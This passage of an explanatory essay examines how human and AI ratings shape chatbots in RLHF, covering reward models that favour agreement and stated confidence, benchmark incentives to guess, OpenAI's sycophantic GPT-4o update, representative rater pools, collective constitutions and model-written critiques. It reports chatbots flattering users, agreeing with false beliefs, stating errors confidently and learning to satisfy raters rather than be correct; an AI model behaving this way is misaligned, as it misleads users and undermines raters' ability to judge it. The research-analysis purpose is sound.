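More reassuringly, the factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0. If the starting version already knows the facts and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, training with the same scores and β = 0.1 raises this to just 7%. So the danger is greatest on questions where the chatbot was unsure before training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest.

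The reward models therefore gave corrections higher scores on most of the prompts, and optimising against them made the chatbot more truthful on those prompts. But a reward model that is right 60–70% of the time will still push a chatbot towards the user's mistake on about a third of questions. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model agreed with mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

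In their theory, the problem comes from raters, because a reward model with unlimited data would copy raters' preferences. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured only reward models. If a reward model hasn't learned the answer to a trivia question, it could give a high score to a fluent false answer that an informed rater would have rejected.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. Earlier results on raters' preference for agreement give this idea mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's raters both judged answers to their own prompts, but only the voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral and personal claims.

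As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that, with the right amount, this makes the smallest change to the trained chatbot that stops agreement from increasing. They haven't tested the full method in training. It would also need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a chatbot could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

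### Do reward models favour high stated confidence?

Many users would like a chatbot to say how sure it is. This is only useful if the chatbot is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate answers higher just for stating high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a collection used to test reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score to each answer. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently rated the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair had the high score and the better one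 had the low score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without scores.

This is cleaner evidence than most comparisons of confident and cautious answers, because nothing else differed between the copies. But most preference data contains no answers with confidence scores like these. The reward models may have learned from raters to favor confidence, or they may just associate "Confidence: 9" with praise, such as a film review's nine out of ten.

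Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first gives the reward model extra training on existing comparisons, with confidence scores added. It learns to score an answer that raters chose higher when the stated confidence is high, and an answer they rejected higher when it is low. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during the chatbot's training:

corrected score = r + 2(r − r_avg)(s − 0.5)

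Here r is the answer's score without the confidence line, r_avg is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, claiming 90% confidence gets a bonus of 0.8, and claiming 10% gets a penalty of 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average, claiming 90% gets the penalty and claiming 10% gets the bonus.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half.

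| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 | 59% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 | 58% |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Corrected score | 77.0% | 4.6 | 58% |

The second correction removed most of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. But the model's confidence still barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, since 58% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The correction seems mainly to have lowered the model's confidence on right and wrong answers alike. A user would learn that the chatbot is wrong about a quarter of the time, but not which answers to check.

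Both corrections use the raters' choice, or the reward model's imitation of it, as a sign that an answer is correct, without any check on whether it is true. If the same error convinces most raters, the corrections will train the chatbot to state it with high confidence.

### Calibration before and after training

The table also shows that ordinary RLHF reduced the calibration error for Llama 3 8B in 9 of the 12 tests, although Leng and colleagues say that it generally made calibration worse. For the other model, Mistral 7B, the error rose in most tests, but by less than two points.

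This happened partly because RLHF also made Llama more accurate. On school mathematics problems, when the model reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was always overconfident, its average stated confidence is the sum of the two numbers, or about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. A chatbot can therefore become both more confident and better calibrated if its accuracy rises more than its confidence.

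Older evidence concerned the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, not the confidence expressed in its wording. Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the studies that found overconfidence after RLHF, and mention that training may have sharpened the models' probabilities. Sharpening can make a model overconfident even if raters don't prefer confident wording. Suppose a model assigns its top answer to each question a probability of 70%, and those answers are right 70% of the time. If training triples the odds of each top answer, its probability rises to 87.5%, but the top answers stay the same and are still right only 70% of the time.

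The GPT-4 result is now dated, but confidence still seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In a more recent test, *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedges were only a weak sign of error. Some questions left out essential information, such as which person or place they were about. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, but they pointed out the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 cases.

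Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic language, so the usual problem is a false claim stated plainly. The test covered finished models and didn't compare them with earlier versions, so it doesn't show whether ratings caused the problem. A model never trained on ratings might hedge just as badly.

### Accuracy gains and other causes of overconfidence

Training on ratings can also reduce errors. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 and did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Some of the improvement came from an earlier stage in which InstructGPT learned to imitate answers written by people, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. Leng and colleagues started with models that had already been through an imitation stage. In their experiment, ordinary RLHF raised Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.1%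 to 46.5% when the model answered directly, but lowered it slightly, from 41.7% to 41.1%, when the model reasoned first.

A chatbot can make fewer errors while the remaining ones become harder to spot. To illustrate, we can combine the rates at which GPT-3 and InstructGPT made things up with the acceptance rates from Wen and colleagues' programming task. If 41% of answers are wrong and people accept 30% of those, about 12% of all answers will mislead someone. If 21% are wrong and people accept 48% of those, about 10% will. Users are slightly better off in the second case, even though each error is much more likely to fool them. The numbers come from unrelated tasks, so they only show that the two effects can roughly cancel out.

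Raters aren't the only reason chatbots guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some false statements come from pre-training, because a model that can't distinguish a fact from a plausible error will sometimes produce the error. They argue that the problem persists because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards will therefore prefer models that guess.

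Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for made-up facts. If a wrong answer lost one point, for instance, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right. They argue from incentives and don't measure how much overconfidence comes from benchmarks and how much from raters. But their argument applies equally to training with verifiable rewards, which involves no raters. If an automatic check gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, a chatbot trained on it will learn to guess.

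## Would a larger or more representative group of raters help?

A developer who normally collects one judgement per pair of answers could ask three raters and go with the majority. If each rater independently has a probability p of picking the correct answer, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 70%, this gives 78%, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. But if each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right, as in the example of raters who believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

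Real raters probably face both situations. Imagine that they are right 80% of the time on four questions in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where the false answer is more convincing. The average rater is still right 70% of the time, but adding raters now helps much less:

| Each rater's chance of being right | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
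| 70% on every question | 70% | 78% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 35% | 32% | nearly 0% |
| 80% on four questions in five, 30% on the fifth | 70% | 76% | 79% | about 80% |

In the last row, a very large group gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. A developer who knows only that raters are right 70% of the time on average can't tell whether hiring more of them would bring the majority's accuracy close to 100% or leave it at 80%.

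Extra votes also cost money. With three raters per pair instead of one, the same budget covers a third as many pairs, but the developer can see where people disagree.

Developers can also do better by accounting for differences between raters than by counting every vote equally. *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, a blog post by a statistician, describes a method that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 for combining doctors' readings of medical records. It estimates each rater's accuracy and bias from how the raters agree with one another, then uses those estimates to find the most likely correct label for each item. For example, a strict rater might flag 90% of harmful answers but also 60% of harmless ones. A flag from this rater raises the odds of harm by a factor of only 1.5, whereas a pass lowers them by a factor of four.

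The post suggests applying a later version of the method, cultural consensus theory, to chatbots. This version allows more than one consensus, so a group with different values needn't look like bad raters. But neither version has an answer key, so when most raters share an error, the few who are right look inaccurate.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

Users can supply far more ratings than any team of contractors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training as an extra reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

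OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. The main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 higher, so the frank answer leads by 0.1 overall. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out giving both equally often would flatter 27% of the time. If other changes then shrink the main signal's penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 while the thumbs signal stays the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the chatbot gives it 73% of the time.

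Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these hands-on tests, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

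The trial with users was a poor safeguard because, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. If most users enjoy a little flattery, a trial with ten times as many people would only have given a more precise estimate of their approval. The testers did better in this case, but their vague unease about tone is weak evidence that small expert teams reliably catch such problems.

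The episode doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI published no test of those ratings by themselves and didn't say how many people's ratings it used. The episode also didn't test a representative group of raters. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but users choose whether to rate replies, and those who do may differ from those who don't. They also rate replies to their own messages, which are often about their own plans and feelings.

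When people give a rating may matter as much as who gives it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant might enjoy the answer on Monday and regret it by Friday. A thumbs-up on Monday would record only the enjoyment, even if the raters perfectly represented all users.

### Three roles for raters

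Whether a group of raters needs to be representative depends on what the developer wants from it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Asking raters whether a joke about priests is offensive can illustrate the differences.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the chatbot's designers, who would judge every answer themselves if they had time. Raters should judge a joke, for example, by what the company would think of it. The developer should hire people who tend to agree with the designers. It can treat disagreement as error and overrule any rater. Raters from one city could be fine for this purpose, and could be better than a cross-section of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tested applicants for agreement with them.

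Raters who provide evidence know something that the designers don't. To check whether the joke misquotes the Bible, the developer needs people who know the Bible, and if they disagree, somebody is wrong. The usual way to learn whether the community finds the joke offensive is to ask a sample that resembles the community. A 60–40 split is then the finding, and forcing raters to agree would hide it. Coyne thinks Anthropic mostly treated raters as evidence in its 2022 project, since it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

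Coyne argues that a wide range of raters can matter more than correct proportions when ratings are used as evidence about harm. A proportional pool of 40 might include no wheelchair users, though they may be the first to notice that some travel advice is useless or dangerous to them. Including five would make the pool less representative but better at finding such problems.

Raters with authority have a say because they represent the people whom the decision affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The developer must choose them randomly or in some other representative way, and must agree to be bound to some extent by their decisions. The raters should then settle disagreements by a fair procedure. This is usually majority rule, although some philosophers doubt that it is fair to permanent minorities. An unfairly chosen group would lack authority even if its verdict on the joke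 matched the public's.

Mixing these roles can defeat the purpose of recruiting a cross-section of the public. If a company drops the raters who disagree with its staff, those who remain no longer represent the public. Coyne also warns that a company could present its own choices as the public's and so appear less responsible for harm.

Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. The company could decide how chatty its product should be, knowledgeable raters could check medicine doses, and the public could have a say on political controversies. One of his examples is debatable. He would let the public help decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer, even though he accepts that the question has a correct answer. A vote could then lead the chatbot to withhold that answer. Coyne also doesn't say how a developer should combine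 the separate ratings when they conflict.

### A trained team or a public sample?

A small trained team makes the most sense where the company sets the standard or where a question has a right answer. Its members can learn a long set of guidelines, ask about difficult cases and take time to check facts. One rater who is right 90% of the time does about as well as a majority vote of nine raters who are each right 70% of the time. It is also clearer who is responsible, because the company chose both the people and the rules. But a team selected for agreement with the designers may share their blind spots, and training can't teach its members what other groups, such as pensioners in Brazil, want from a chatbot.

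A public sample is better for finding out what people want, and it doesn't have to be enormous if it is selected well. A random sample of 1,000 users can estimate the share who prefer answer A to within about 3 percentage points, whether the chatbot has one million users or 900 million. A million volunteers could give a worse estimate if people with one preference are more likely to volunteer.

When some groups are underrepresented, a developer can give their ratings more weight. If people over 60 are 20% of users but 5% of raters, each of their ratings should count 4 times and each of the others about 0.84 times. This corrects the average if the older raters resemble older users. It also makes the average less precise, about as precise as an unweighted average of two-thirds as many ratings. Weighting can't represent a group with no raters or correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

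### Asking the public for principles

A developer can ask the public what rules a chatbot should follow instead of asking them to compare thousands of answers. This suits Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model compares answers using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate such principles more easily than the unexplained choices of crowd raters.

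In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues had 1,002 American adults help write a constitution. The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily race, which the recruiting company didn't track. It left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and ideas that the training couldn't implement.

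An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of approval:

consensus = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

The researchers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This meant a statement needed a score of at least 0.723, which is what about 85% approval in each group would give. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would have the approval of about 79% of all participants, but it would score only 0.475 and fail.

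*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects the smaller voting group, but a 10% minority within each group could oppose a statement unanimously and still lose, because the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The formula protects people whose votes on many subjects set them apart, but not those who differ from the rest of their group on one subject, however much they care about it.

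The researchers trained two models with the same data and settings but different constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The two models did almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

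Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The paper labels the harmlessness scores inconsistently, but the difference was small either way. A gap of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer one model to the other about 53% of the time.

On OpinionQA, the model shaped by the public's input matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, across groups from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the emphasis on impartiality led it to decline more of the questions. People may hold firm opinions without wanting a chatbot to express any, so how closely a model's survey answers match the public's is a poor measure of whether it behaves as the public wants.

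We can't tell whether the reduction in bias came from asking a representative group or from the wording the group happened to produce. Anthropic's staff could presumably have written an equally impartial constitution. This objection matters less if the aim is to give the public a say, because then it also matters who wrote the rules. But the public had no influence on one large part of the training, since both models learned to be helpful from the same existing human ratings.

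### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

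Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which OpenAI chose. The reasoning model had also learned from human preferences earlier in its training, so some of the agreement may come from that rather than from the Model Spec.

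OpenAI drafted changes based on the disagreements, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It didn't ask the participants whether the drafts expressed what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because participants judged each answer separately and didn't have to consider, for example, how a permissive rule on political persuasion might work across millions of conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that such an automated process might not seem legitimate enough, and that for some disagreements no single default would satisfy everyone.

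### Do the answers differ enough?

Even an ideal group of raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others prefer a secular one. If the chatbot never offers a religious reply, raters can't show that they want one by comparing its answers.

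To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers also tested 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of participants had average scores within the models' range.

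The 41% figure is probably an overestimate of the mismatch. Each participant made only about seven relevant choices on each of the two value scales, so someone with no real leaning could easily have ended up well to one side by chance. The main analysis also left out cases where participants chose an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and some participants may have liked those answers best. But the narrowness of the models' answers doesn't depend on the survey. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four responses that "represent diverse values", 60% did.

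They then tested whether the extra variety helps in training. GPT-4o chose the answers that better fitted a particular value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, expressed the value better than the untrained versions only about half the time. Those trained on the deliberately varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes preferences easier to learn but doesn't show whether people would like the trained models.

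Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. By their count, Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 had 115 raters. With the same illustrative ρ of 0.05, the new comparisons would count as about 56,000 independent ones, compared with about 780 from OpenAI's 40 raters. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single question. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

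This kind of data is expensive to collect, as raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. Researchers balanced only a subset of 2,215 people by age, gender and ethnicity, and the dataset can't represent people in the many countries it left out.

### Training that keeps disagreement

A varied pool may change little if the developer then reduces everyone's ratings to one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning instead gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

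P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. The model can infer the spread because answers that divide people win a moderate share of votes against both strong and weak alternatives. An answer that nearly everyone considers average would lose heavily to a strong one and easily beat a weak one.

A developer can then avoid answers that a sizeable minority would hate. For example, if one answer has an average of 1 and a spread of 2, its tenth percentile is about −1.6. A less exciting answer with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2 has a tenth percentile of about 0.2. Training on the tenth percentile instead of the average would favour the second answer. This may make the chatbot bland, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the unhappiest people. Careless clicking can also look like real disagreement.

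In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve disagreement in the form of written criteria. Participants in OpenAI's survey wrote and rated criteria for good answers, which sometimes conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. For each prompt, one version of the dataset keeps about 15 criteria, including conflicting ones. The other keeps at most four compatible criteria and, as the researchers acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views.

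They then had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. With either version of the criteria, individuals preferred the answer that met them better a little over 60% of the time. This was true of both the people who had written the criteria and newcomers, which suggests that the first group's views carried over to others. The criteria predicted the whole crowd's ranking more accurately, matching its order on 75% of pairs with the conflicting version and 76% with the compatible one.

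Keeping the conflicting criteria therefore brought no gain in this test. But the researchers had turned both versions into a single score for each answer, so the test couldn't show whether the version with the conflicts served minorities better. That version also has a practical drawback, because no answer can satisfy criteria that contradict each other.

Another approach gives priority to whichever group is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each group and trains the chatbot to maximise

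the smallest of (average r_1, average r_2, …)

where r_1 is the first group's reward, r_2 the second's and so on. In one test with GPT-4 as the judge, the groups had opposing preferences and one was ten times larger. Training on a single reward gave win rates of 55.1% for the larger group's preferences and 45.1% for the smaller group's. The new method raised these to 57.5% and 60.0%.

Both groups gained in that test, but that won't always be possible. If one answer is worth 0.9 to each of nine people and 0.2 to a tenth, and another is worth 0.6 to each of the nine and 0.5 to the tenth, the method picks the second. The tenth person gains 0.3, but the other nine lose 0.3 each. The developer also has to decide which groups to include.

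The method also needs enough ratings from the group it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that results for the minority got worse as its share of the data shrank. A sample that matches the population could therefore serve a small minority badly, so a developer who wants to protect that minority should recruit more of its members than a proportional sample would include.

Developers can also learn a separate reward for each user or type of user, instead of looking for one chatbot that suits everyone. Zhang and colleagues' training experiment gives this some support, because the same Llama models could learn opposite values from suitable comparisons. But they trained models towards general values, and learning one person's tastes takes many ratings from that person. The median rater completed 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment, and most users will never rate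 that many.

Tailoring a chatbot more closely to each user may also encourage flattery. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Personalised rewards could work well for people who want shorter answers or a religious tone. But on questions of fact, they would also reward answers that match a user's misconceptions, so someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia could train the chatbot to agree.

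## How can ratings be made more accurate?

A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia could correct the mistake in a minute by checking a good source. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to give raters such sources by training a version of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages it found, and cite them in its answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quoted passages.

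OpenAI prepared these raters more thoroughly than most, with an instruction video, a 17-page manual and a paid trial of a few hours. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison, while Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters probably had less than three minutes. In the full procedure, OpenAI's raters rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and only then chose the better answer.

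Raters judged whether each claim was backed by a reliable source or was common knowledge. They didn't have to research whether it was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be too difficult and subjective. Most people can, however, check a claim against a quoted passage.

The finished WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the TruthfulQA questions, more than GPT-3 did. This doesn't measure how much the sources helped raters, because WebGPT could also look things up. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, almost the same as InstructGPT's raters. However, the tasks differed, and the researchers counted half an agreement when one rater chose a tie and the other preferred an answer. Even with the passages in front of them, raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

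Quoted sources can also introduce a new error, because false claims can have sources too. When someone asked whether making a wish in a dream would bring success, WebGPT quoted an unreliable page and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for picking passages that raters will find convincing, even if the evidence as a whole points the other way. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so users may check it less.

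WebGPT's roughly 21,500 comparisons took ten minutes each, or about 3,600 hours in total. Rating this carefully takes so long that projects tend to use few raters. WebGPT had 56, but five of them supplied about half the data, which makes the effective number of raters 18 at most.

### Experts and marked errors

Hiring people who know the subject should help most where a source is hard to interpret, but general experience may not be enough. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where contractors from ChatGPT's rater pool reviewed computer code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, a programming language. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

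The reviewers still missed many of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately planted, and language models caught substantially more. The researchers thought this was mainly because the reviewers wrote short reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find. Better reviewers surely exist, as the researchers acknowledged, but to find them a developer would need to test applicants on the kind of question they will judge, not just ask for years of experience.

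Another remedy is to ask raters to mark specific errors instead of only giving an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues had some success with a list of error types. In McAleese and colleagues' study, two contractors often disagreed about which of two code reviews was better, but they agreed much more about whether a review mentioned a specific bug that someone had already described.

It is less clear whether marked errors improve training. Nakano and colleagues tried using raters' marks on individual claims to train WebGPT's reward model, but this didn't make it significantly better at predicting the raters' overall choices. Predicting those choices may be the wrong test, because raters might choose an answer even after marking one of its claims as unsupported. In that case, a reward model that learned to penalise unsupported claims would be more useful but would predict the raters' choices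 less well. Raters could also skip the marks in most comparisons, so the model had fewer of them to learn from.

A checklist of errors could also lead raters to stop looking for anything that isn't on it. McAleese and colleagues found a similar problem in a model they trained to find bugs like the planted ones. It learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Critiques written by a model

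McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in a chatbot's answer so that a rater can check them. To make training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF.

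To produce a critique, they searched through 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ · number of passages criticised

A larger λ produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also flag more things that aren't wrong. The researchers didn't know which balance would lead to the best ratings.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the code's errors by itself, and more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been planted. Critic models caught about 54% of the planted bugs even in the tenth of cases where another model, trained to detect altered code, had been most confidently wrong.

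False alarms were common, though. In one program that was supposed to open files only from a safe folder, CriticGPT correctly identified a way for users to get around the restriction. But it also listed as a flaw that the program opened files only for reading, even though the task didn't call for writing files. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the originals, but more than critiques contractors wrote alone.

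If most answers are good, a critic's false alarms can outnumber the real errors it catches. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. A critic catches 80 of them but also flags 20% of the 900 good answers. That makes 260 warnings, of which 180 (69%) are false. The ratings improve only if raters can dismiss most of those 180.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

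This result suggests that critiques can uncover errors that one rater missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, so the two figures describe different sets of answers. The researchers also had no independent record of which answers were wrong, so they couldn't rule out that some reviewers believed a persuasive but mistaken critique. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either false or too minor to change the rating much.

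The critics didn't significantly help with difficult competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and couldn't run them. These results are from 2024. Today's models would probably find more of the bugs, but they also write more complicated programs, so raters may not have an easier job now. The researchers never trained a chatbot on ratings made with critiques, and they warned that critics could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

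### When the assistant is wrong

Help from an AI model can make raters less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with various kinds of help from an AI assistant. When raters saw the assistant's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the assistant had got wrong. Telling them how confident the assistant was didn't prevent this.

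Two other formats, one showing only search results and the other a debate between opposing verdicts, avoided the problem. They didn't make raters less accurate when the assistant was wrong, but they also didn't help when it was right, so raters may have ignored them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also raises the concern that raters will defer to the assistant if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation, and there is little point in asking raters who always defer.

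Raters who defer to an assistant also all make the same mistakes. Suppose unaided raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five will then be right 84% of the time. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, any single rater who copies it will become more accurate. But if all five copy it, their majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their unanimous votes will make the assistant's mistakes look certain. A developer could have raters record one verdict before they see the assistant's and another after. This would at least show how often the assistant changed their minds, and experts could check a sample to see whether the changes were improvements.

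### Waiting for the consequences

Some answers are easier to rate after people have used them. Suppose someone asks on Friday whether a shop is open on Sunday. One chatbot says yes, and another says the hours have changed recently and suggests calling. The person may prefer the first answer at the time, but prefer the second after finding the shop closed on Sunday. Collecting the rating on Sunday would therefore reward the more useful answer. Delayed ratings might also have helped prevent the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

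Delaying the ratings brings a different selection problem, because people whose plans failed may be more likely to reply. If 10% of 1,000 users had a bad outcome, and 40% of those reply compared with 5% of the others, the developer receives 40 complaints and 45 favourable reports, so the advice would seem to fail almost half the time. A comparison between two answers would be less distorted if the same reply rates applied to both, but a wrong answer that angers users would look worse than a wrong answer that is polite.

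Outcomes also depend on luck, so someone who bets their savings on a winning horse may give the chatbot's tip top marks. Waiting for outcomes is a poor way to find errors in medical doses, because those errors could cause serious harm. Delayed feedback therefore seems best suited to small, frequent tasks with a clear result, such as a recipe that works or a software fix that lasts a week.

### AI judges and written rubrics

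A developer can also rely less on human raters by having a language model judge the answers, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Using a model is cheap enough to judge every answer this way. A rubric can also show whether an answer is good, not just whether it is better than another.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combined the two kinds of judgement for search results. An AI judge compared documents found for the same search, and the researchers turned its preferences into Bradley-Terry scores. These scores have no common zero, so a document with a score of 2 for one search may be less useful than a document with 0.5 for another. The judge therefore also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it was on topic and whether it directly answered the query. The researchers fitted

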